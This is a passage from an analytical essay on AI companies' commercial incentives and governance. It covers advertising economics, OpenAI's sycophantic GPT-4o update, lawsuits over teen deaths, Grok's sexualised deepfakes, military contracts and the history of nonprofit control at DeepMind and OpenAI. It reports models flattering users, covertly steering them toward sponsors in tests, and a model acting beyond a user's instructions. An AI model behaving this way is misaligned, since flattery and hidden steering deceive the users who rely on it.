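All these tests put the sponsorship into the model's instructions. A company can instead keep advertisements separate from the answers, as OpenAI says it does in ChatGPT. Advertising may still change what users pay and the quality of the service. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) uses a mathematical model to analyse these effects.

In their model, a monopoly platform offers a range of plans, each with a quality q, an amount of advertising α between 0 and 1, and a price T. A user who values quality at θ gets a benefit of θq(1 − δα) − T, where δ is the share of the service's usefulness that full advertising destroys, perhaps because users trust the answers less or hold back private details. The platform collects the price and advertising revenue, and pays for computing. Better answers make its advertisements more valuable, because an AI model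 that can infer what users want can match them with more suitable products.

The platform can't see how much each customer values quality, so it has to stop its best customers from switching to a cheaper plan. It can do this by making cheaper plans less attractive.

In a numerical example, users are spread evenly between θ = 0 and θ = 1, full advertising destroys half the service's usefulness, the advertising return to quality is 0.2, and the return that doesn't depend on quality is 0.1. Without advertising, the platform provides no useful service to the half of users below θ = 0.5, because a decent cheap plan would cost it too much premium revenue. With advertising, everyone above 0.3 gets some useful service, so another fifth of all users are served. Users between 0.3 and 0.7 see the maximum amount of advertising and are better off than without it.

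Every user with θ above 0.7 is worse off. Those below about 0.84 see some advertising and get a lower-quality service, while those above it see no advertising but pay more. For example, a user at θ = 0.9 pays about 0.585 for the same service that would have cost her 0.56 without advertising in the system, because the plans she might have switched to have become worse.

Ji and colleagues find that in some conditions a moderate limit on advertising is best for users overall, which complicates the case for a ban. Such a limit makes the cheaper plans more useful, which gives premium users a better alternative and forces the platform to charge them less. A complete ban would remove the advertising revenue that funds the cheapest plans.

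That conclusion depends on having no competitors, since a rival could offer the premium user a better price. It also assumes that users know how much advertising has worsened a plan when they choose it, so that making the service less useful loses the platform money. If a model steers users toward a sponsor without telling them, as most did in Wu and colleagues' tests, users may keep paying as if the advice were impartial, and the platform has much less reason to limit the steering.

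## What companies did when revenue and public welfare pulled apart

The experiments on sycophancy and advertising used simulated customers, whereas the companies' own products have faced real users, rivals and regulators. The best-known cases are a biased sample, because a harmful release attracts reporters and lawyers, while a product that staff quietly cancel usually leaves no public record. Some restraint does become public. OpenAI dropped a planned model after tests found that it could act beyond a user's instructions, as IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reported, and Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model. But the public cases can't establish how often companies put revenue first. They are more useful for learning what made a company change course. Many of the claims are also unproven allegations from ongoing lawsuits.

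### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. Users had posted examples of the model praising absurd business ideas and applauding people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI explained in a post that May that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Williams and colleagues had found almost the same mechanism in their experiment.

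The post also said that the standard tests had looked good and that the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test to confirm this. It launched the update and later called that the wrong decision. The case resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem with the builder, because managers had figures for user approval but only testers' impressions of the harm.

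Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone wanted a sycophantic model to raise revenue. The company stood to gain happier users, and it quickly reversed the decision because the flattery was so obvious that users mocked it. It then promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if users rated the model well.

But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, people who had grown attached to the older model protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. It did not remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. By then, according to the company, only 0.1% of users were choosing the model on a given day, so removing it put little revenue at risk.

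### Lawsuits over young people's deaths

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company put profit over safety by rushing out GPT-4o in 2024 to beat competitors. GPT-4o was the version behind many of the incidents in the lawsuit, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI squeezed its safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

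Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes a filing in which the company argued that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm. In the same filing, OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

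In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million people a week given the 800 million weekly users it claimed at the time. In a group that large, some people will die by suicide whatever a chatbot writes, but a small flaw in how the model handles such conversations will also reach many people in danger. The number of deaths therefore can't settle who is right. The chat logs are better evidence, although even they can't show what a person would have done without the chatbot.

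OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued. Families also sued Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots popular with teenagers, and in November 2025 it went further than OpenAI by stopping under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Both companies may already have been working on safeguards, but the timing suggests that the lawsuits and publicity sped up that work.

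Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, about seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his family's allegation that, 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them. The controls alert a parent only if the parent has linked an account to the child's, so they are of little use to a family that doesn't suspect a problem.

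OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards, in August 2026. That October, a safety institute run by the advocacy group Common Sense Media rated it an "unacceptable risk". In tests with more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, the product offered no source of help a quarter of the time, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026). Testers chose those prompts, so the result doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use, but these were the conversations where good responses mattered most.

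On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of 42 state attorneys general. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the subpoena demands documents on advertising, user engagement and retention, sycophancy, and the treatment of minors and elderly people. *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* (ConsumerAffairs) reports that New York and California lead the inquiry, which is also examining whether ChatGPT's design encourages excessive use. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would engage constructively.

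The inquiry matters beyond its possible penalties because investigators can demand internal records that Frimpong and other outside researchers never saw. If OpenAI's managers set engagement targets that shaped how the model talks to lonely teenagers, those records should show it. They could equally show that managers rejected features that would have raised engagement. The subpoena also came at an awkward time for OpenAI, which had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of $852 billion (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

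Some states sued without waiting for the inquiry to finish. Florida was first, and its Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings. Eight more states sued on 14 October, seeking civil penalties and orders to stop what they call misleading safety claims. Arizona argues that OpenAI let commercial priorities overshadow its public mission, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. OpenAI replied that its protections for young people were ahead of many competitors' and that policy should cover the whole industry.

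Attorneys general have their own incentives, since most are elected and protecting children is popular. Seven of the eight who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) contrasts the eight with the 42 who took action against Meta in 2023. But such cases can become expensive for companies. Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

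Oregon sued on 17 November for at least $2.035 billion, plus penalties. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, so that sum is less than three weeks of its revenue. A settlement as large as Meta's would equal more than five months of revenue. Large awards would raise the share of the harm that a company bears (s in the two-firm example), but only after the harm had occurred and where plaintiffs could prove the company's connection to it.

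### Adult content and advertising

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. OpenAI stood to gain engagement from content that competitors such as Grok already offered. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Adult Mode, Days After Shutting Down Sora*, Altman defended the plan on grounds of freedom, saying that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", and compared its age limit to those on certain films.

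Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed it. OpenAI later fired her, citing a sex discrimination complaint against her, which she disputes. The company denied that the firing was related to her objections. Investors were also worried. In *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, Thubron connects their concern to the scandal over Grok's images and the suicide lawsuits OpenAI already faced.

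OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's adult-content option indefinitely in March 2026, and it still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The company wanted more research on explicit content and emotional attachment. It was also moving money and staff into business products, and it closed its video app, Sora, the same week it postponed the option. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted. But the case shows that investors don't always push companies toward riskier products, since OpenAI's investors could see a competitor's legal trouble and wanted to avoid the same.

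OpenAI also introduced advertising despite opposition. The great majority of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, so advertising lets the company earn money from people it otherwise serves at a loss. Altman had called advertising a last resort in 2024, but in February 2026 OpenAI began testing it in the United States on the free and cheapest paid plans. Zoë Hitzig resigned over the decision that week, and Anthropic promised in Super Bowl commercials to keep Claude free of advertisements.

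OpenAI's rules require advertisements to be labeled and kept separate from the answers, so sponsors don't influence the model's recommendations, unlike in Wu and colleagues' tests. The rules also prohibit showing advertisements to users the company believes are under 18, or in conversations about sensitive subjects such as mental health. They don't address Hitzig's main worry, about engagement, and OpenAI can rewrite them. For now, outsiders are most likely to find out whether she was right through the states' demand for documents about advertising and engagement.

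### Grok's sexualised images of real people

xAI's chatbot, Grok, provides the clearest case of an anti-social use in the consumer market, because most of the people it harmed were not its customers. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X, Musk's social network, could post a photograph of a woman and ask Grok to undress her in the image. xAI stood to gain attention and subscriptions from a product with looser limits than its competitors'. It also had warning, because consumer groups had asked American regulators in August 2025 to investigate the "spicy" setting on an earlier Grok image tool.

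*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok generated at least 23,000 images that sexualised children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample, so it is an estimate and not a minimum. Even half that number would be a serious failure, since other companies had managed to restrict similar tools.

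X first blamed users, referring reporters to a statement that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). It then limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which made abusers easier to identify but also meant that the company was charging for the tool they were using. In mid-January, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and California and Britain had opened investigations, X finally announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

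The restrictions did not fully work. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people after users told it that those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform.

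X and xAI made further changes under British pressure. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In October, Ofcom (2026) announced that it had finished gathering evidence and would decide whether X had complied with its duties on illegal content. During the investigation, Ofcom found that accounts without an age check could sometimes access pornography on X, and X fixed the problem. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, also stopped British users from making or viewing pornography with the separate Grok service and barred its companion characters from sexually explicit conversations, according to UA.News' *Ofcom probes X over online safety laws*.

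These are real changes, but ten months after the scandal Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law. A European Union ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026. The European Commission is also investigating X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's existing law on online platforms, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced that one. Speed matters because a fine a year later does little for a woman whose photograph has already spread.

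### Google's weapons pledge and OpenAI's military contracts

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest the next year, and around a dozen resigned. In response, Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It remained open to other military work, such as cybersecurity and training.

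Google removed those two bans in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but no longer names uses it will refuse. The original pledge was voluntary, so no outsider could enforce it.

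In June and July 2025, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Google's contract is worth less than 0.1% of its parent Alphabet's 2024 revenue of $350 billion, so it alone is a poor explanation for the reversal. Larger cloud contracts may have mattered more. Executives may also have changed their minds after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and public evidence can't separate the two motives.

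OpenAI changed its policy more gradually. In January 2024 it removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses, though it kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons or harm people. That December it agreed to work with Anduril, a defence company, on systems that protect against drones. Its Pentagon contract followed in June 2025.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, hours after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI said the deal ruled out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Critics objected that it also allowed "all lawful purposes", and that American agencies can lawfully buy a great deal of personal data from brokers. Sensor Tower, which tracks apps, estimated that American uninstalls of ChatGPT nearly quadrupled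 in a day. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of robotics, resigned.

Altman conceded within days that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording against deliberately surveilling Americans, including with commercially bought data. This is one of the few cases of a company tightening a government contract after a public backlash. But OpenAI kept the contract, and outsiders can't observe what happens on a classified network.

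### Why military work might serve the public

Whether any of this work is anti-social depends on what one thinks of the military uses. Supporters argue that democracies must deter armed rivals, who will build these systems whatever Google decides. Better analysis of drone footage could also mean fewer strikes on the wrong building. And voters choose the government that commands the army, but not the executives who write usage policies. On this view, the company that refuses to sell is the one that harms outsiders, because citizens lose some of the protection they have paid for.

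Critics answer that voters have little control over secret programmes and that "lawful" can be a low standard when the law is older than the technology. For example, an agency might legally buy location records and then use AI to track millions of people in a way no legislature has debated. A model that is good enough to summarise intelligence reports can also be too unreliable to choose a target without human review.

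These positions are compatible for many uses. Someone can support missile defence, logistics and intelligence work and still oppose a weapon that selects and attacks people on its own. It is harder to settle who should decide which uses are acceptable when the supplier and an elected government disagree.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

Anthropic was already a military supplier when its dispute with the Pentagon began. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. He supported partly autonomous weapons and foreign intelligence work. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either excluded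 use but would not let a supplier set the limits.

The day after Anthropic's listing, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the company's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If he is right, the limits affected much more ordinary military work than Anthropic's public account implies. The same article reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, so the terms allowed some wartime uses.

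Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million, little more than 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In retaliation, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, a label it normally reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries. The designation allowed the department to bar defence contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that month that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

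The Pentagon had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the first designation. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found it was "unlawful retaliation". The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and Anthropic was not an adversary.

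The other law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation. The majority held that the law required no hostile intent, and that the order resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public advocacy.

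The Pentagon's strongest argument was that soldiers could die if an unreliable model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports the Pentagon's evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

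The evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use was thinner. The government dropped its claim that, after deployment, the company could manipulate Claude Gov, its version for government customers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that standard, almost any AI supplier could be a risk. The possibility that a supplier will refuse a request is a good reason for the government to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to stop other companies from using that supplier in their defence work.

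The case was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed similar rulings that favoured the executive.

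The second designation remains in force, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. If it did, any AI company deciding whether to refuse a military use would have to weigh losing not only the contract but also every customer that does defence work.

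Anthropic's refusal is the best evidence among these cases that a company will accept a serious commercial cost to keep a limit. Refusing also had some benefits for the company, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart after the break with the Pentagon, and giving in might have led staff to leave. But Anthropic kept its position after the designation, when the possible losses were much larger than any likely gain in subscriptions. It is less certain whether the public benefited, because the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI. OpenAI put similar limits in its own agreement, which suggests that Anthropic's refusal may have influenced what its competitors could accept without embarrassment.

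### Where the corrections came from

Several pressures usually arrived together, so identifying the main source of each correction takes some judgement. For example, lawsuits drew press coverage, which prompted regulators to act. No control body is credited with the change in any of the accounts above, although boards and trustees do most of their work in private.

| Case | What the company did | Main source of the correction | Other pressure |
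|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI withdrew it within days | Customers | Press; testers inside the company had doubts before launch |
| Young users and self-harm | OpenAI added parental controls and a version for teenagers | Courts, through families' lawsuits | Press and state governments |
| Adult content | OpenAI postponed it indefinitely | Inside the company | Investors; lawsuits over other harms |
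| Advertising in ChatGPT | OpenAI went ahead under its own rules | No correction so far | A resignation; the 42-state inquiry |
| Grok's sexualised images | xAI restricted image editing and, in Britain, sexual content | Government | Press and campaign groups |
| Google's weapons work | Google left Project Maven and made a pledge in 2018, then removed it in 2025 | Inside the company, from staff | Press |
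| OpenAI's classified contract | OpenAI added limits on surveillance | Customers and the press | A resignation |
| Anthropic's military limits | Anthropic kept them and went to court | Inside the company, before any deployment it objected to | Government pushed the other way; courts have split |

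## How founding controls changed at DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI

Control bodies may have played so little visible part in those cases because three of the companies had already weakened their founding protections or never secured them. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for independence but did not get it. OpenAI's nonprofit kept legal control of the business but gave up its right to all profit above a cap. xAI never had a control body and quietly dropped its status as a benefit corporation.

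A nonprofit needs control of the company to stop a harmful release, however much money it receives. If it keeps control but gets only a minority of the profit, it can still stop the release, though investors and staff will have more to gain by resisting that decision.

### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for an estimated $650 million, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. The laboratory could have stayed independent, but Google offered cash and computing power. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, wanted safeguards in return. 9to5Google, citing a profile in The Economist's magazine *1843*, reports that the two sides signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement would stop Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property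 on its own. If DeepMind created artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, an ethics board would have sole control of it.

These promises covered only control. DeepMind's shareholders sold their shares, so Google owned the profits from the start. The board's reported power also applied to something that did not yet exist, so it had no obvious say over the ordinary products Google might build from DeepMind's research.

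Google kept the board's membership secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was doing anything. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, a safety council set up as part of the sale met once at SpaceX, and Musk thought it was worthless. Musk had fallen out with Google's founders over AI by the time he gave that account, so he was not a neutral witness.

DeepMind's health business had a more open form of oversight. In 2016 the company appointed a panel of independent reviewers, who published reports on its work with British hospitals. Two years later, Google absorbed the team behind Streams, DeepMind's app for hospital staff, and the panel closed. DeepMind said the panel suited a British business but was unlikely to suit a global one. That is a fair reason to redesign a panel, but closing it ended that outside scrutiny as the product moved closer to the parent company.

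### The failed bid for independence

Meanwhile, DeepMind's senior managers were seeking a separate legal structure. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the talks said the founders' ideas included a structure used by nonprofit groups. The founders reasoned that a single corporation should not control the kind of powerful AI they were researching.

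Google ended the talks in 2021. That April, Hassabis told staff that the effort was over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Fudzilla (2021) reported that the board included Suleyman, who had moved from DeepMind to Google, and that Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, was about to join. The board was not a control body, because these executives worked for the company that stood to profit from the projects, and nothing in the reported arrangement gave them a legal duty to anyone else. They could still review a project carefully, and with far more knowledge of it than an outsider would have.

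Google never published a full explanation of why it kept control of DeepMind, but it had a clear financial interest in doing so. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. Google had paid for the research, so it had little reason to give up control of it. It could also argue that the company legally responsible for a product should be able to decide how to build it. An independent DeepMind would still have needed someone to pay for its computers.

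The founders also reportedly obtained a promise in 2014 that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. TIME reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking the company to end military customers' access to its technology and to set up a new body to enforce that limit. Their request suggests that they didn't think the existing review board could enforce it. Google dropped its own weapons pledge six months after TIME's report.

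Because DeepMind had no separate legal structure, its independence came to depend heavily on Hassabis's personal standing at Google. That standing grew in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put him in charge of the combined laboratory. But in August 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced that he was giving up the day-to-day job. ITPro reports that he became chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and remained DeepMind's chair, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the laboratory. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said the new role would let Hassabis concentrate on shaping the future of AGI. There is no sign that he stepped back because of a dispute over safety. But Google could change the laboratory's leadership without asking an independent board, which the founders had tried to prevent.

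### From a research charity to capped profits

OpenAI's founders tried to avoid DeepMind's problem by having no owners. They set up a nonprofit in December 2015 and said it would work for humanity without having to produce a financial return. Backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations.

That was far too little to train the most advanced models. In early 2018, Musk proposed to take control of OpenAI, either by owning most of a new for-profit arm or by merging the organisation into Tesla, his car company. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever refused. Musk left the board that year.

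In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among staff and backers. It also made an unusual promise to stop competing with another project and help it instead, if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI suggested that this promise might apply once the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

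In theory, this offered a way out of the race between two firms, because a laboratory that joins its rival has no reason to skip tests to beat it. But OpenAI had to judge for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was, and no rival could sue it for deciding that the conditions hadn't been met.

In March 2019, OpenAI created a capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control. It said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and wanted to raise the money while still serving its mission. The first investors' returns were limited to 100 times what they put in, with lower multiples expected for later investors. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later.

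OpenAI also tried to keep people with a financial stake from deciding how far the mission should give way to profit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company, and those directors could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

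OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was generous and could be raised. According to 2023 press reports, the company had agreed to let it rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times the investment would pass 600 times after ten years. The nonprofit's board had the power to agree to such changes, which reduced the nonprofit's claim on future profits.

### The board's attempt to dismiss Altman

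By November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Four of them, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, removed Altman on 17 November. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day. The board's only explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

The directors later gave more detail. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund and had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in a 2025 deposition that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, several witnesses, including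 Toner and McCauley, described concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to AP's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

OpenAI's later directors rejected this account, and the outside review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. But if Altman gave the board false information about safety, that breakdown was a safety problem, because the directors relied on him for most of what they knew.

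The staff's response decided the matter within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman, and Sutskever signed it too. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. It already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the computers OpenAI used, so the staff could have continued much of the same work there. The superstakeholder argument describes this kind of power.

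The board could have let OpenAI collapse. The New York Times reported that when executives warned Toner the company might collapse, she replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. That is a defensible reading of the nonprofit's duty, which was to humanity and not to the company. But most of the researchers would have moved to Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority, so destroying OpenAI might not have made the technology any safer.

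Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. The crisis did not change the nonprofit's legal powers or reduce its claim on profits, but it changed everyone's estimate of what would happen if the board used those powers against the staff's wishes.

### The safety team's missing computing power

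In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI had set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised that over the next four years the team would get 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI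 on readiness for AGI, left in October.

These departures are better evidence than most because Leike named a specific resource, computing power, and Fortune could compare his claim with a published promise. But the promise was vague. It covered four years with no published schedule, so if OpenAI planned to provide most of the computing power later, it had not strictly broken the promise after ten months. The promise was also less generous than it sounded. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and three times as much a year later, the full 20 units promised would have been less than 7% of the new total.

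Because OpenAI dissolved the team, there is no way to find out whether it would eventually have kept its promise. The company said it would spread the work across its research groups, which might help safety researchers influence products. But outsiders can check a promise to give a named team a stated share of computing power much more easily than a promise that everyone will work on safety.

Nobody could have enforced the promise, either. The team had to request computers from managers who were also allocating them to products, and it had no right of appeal to the nonprofit's board. Vox also revealed that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, staff who publicly criticised the company after leaving could lose their vested shares. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and OpenAI released former employees from it.

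### The plan to end nonprofit control

According to Transformer, news broke in September 2024 that Altman planned to take control of the business away from the nonprofit. That December, OpenAI argued publicly that it needed far more capital than its founders had imagined and that investors wanted conventional shares. Under its plan, the business would become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would exchange its control for shares and become a very rich charity working on health care, education and science.

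Investors who provided $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, led a round of up to $40 billion in March 2025 and could cut the total to $20 billion if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervised the nonprofit and could have sued to stop the plan. Former employees and charities petitioned them to do so. In February 2025, Musk complicated the negotiations by leading a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's controlling assets. The board rejected the bid as an attempt to disrupt a competitor, but a public offer of that size made it harder for OpenAI to compensate the nonprofit cheaply.

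On 5 May 2025, OpenAI abandoned its plan to end nonprofit control. Altman said the decision followed talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). The business would still become a public benefit corporation and drop its profit cap, but the nonprofit would choose the business's directors. Altman argued that a more ordinary structure would make it easier to raise capital and buy other companies. He said raising money might be easier still as a "fully normal company", but the new arrangement was "well over the bar" of what OpenAI needed.

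That remark undercuts the case OpenAI had made five months earlier. If investors would pay for shares in a company that a nonprofit controls, OpenAI did not have to end that control to raise the money. By May 2026, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion with the nonprofit still in control, according to AP. The share price is consistent with two explanations. Investors may have minded the limit on their profits much more than the nonprofit's power, or they may have stopped expecting, after November 2023, that the nonprofit would use its power against them.

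### The October 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI completed the new structure on 28 October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) valued the OpenAI Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. He wrote that the nonprofit now had a "direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the cap, it might have waited many years for investors to collect their share. The foundation announced $25 billion of spending on health and on making society more resilient to AI.

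The Foundation kept the formal power to choose OpenAI Group's directors, and the restructuring agreements added safety conditions. But Transformer reports that almost the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation's directors would mainly be overseeing themselves. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who served only on the Foundation's board.

Another founding control changed in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Previously, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's later technology if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. This was meant to prevent a commercial partner from controlling the most powerful systems. Under the October terms, an independent panel must verify any such declaration, and Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if they reach human-level intelligence. The panel protects Microsoft from a declaration made just to escape the contract,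 but it also means OpenAI can no longer end Microsoft's access by declaring AGI on its own.

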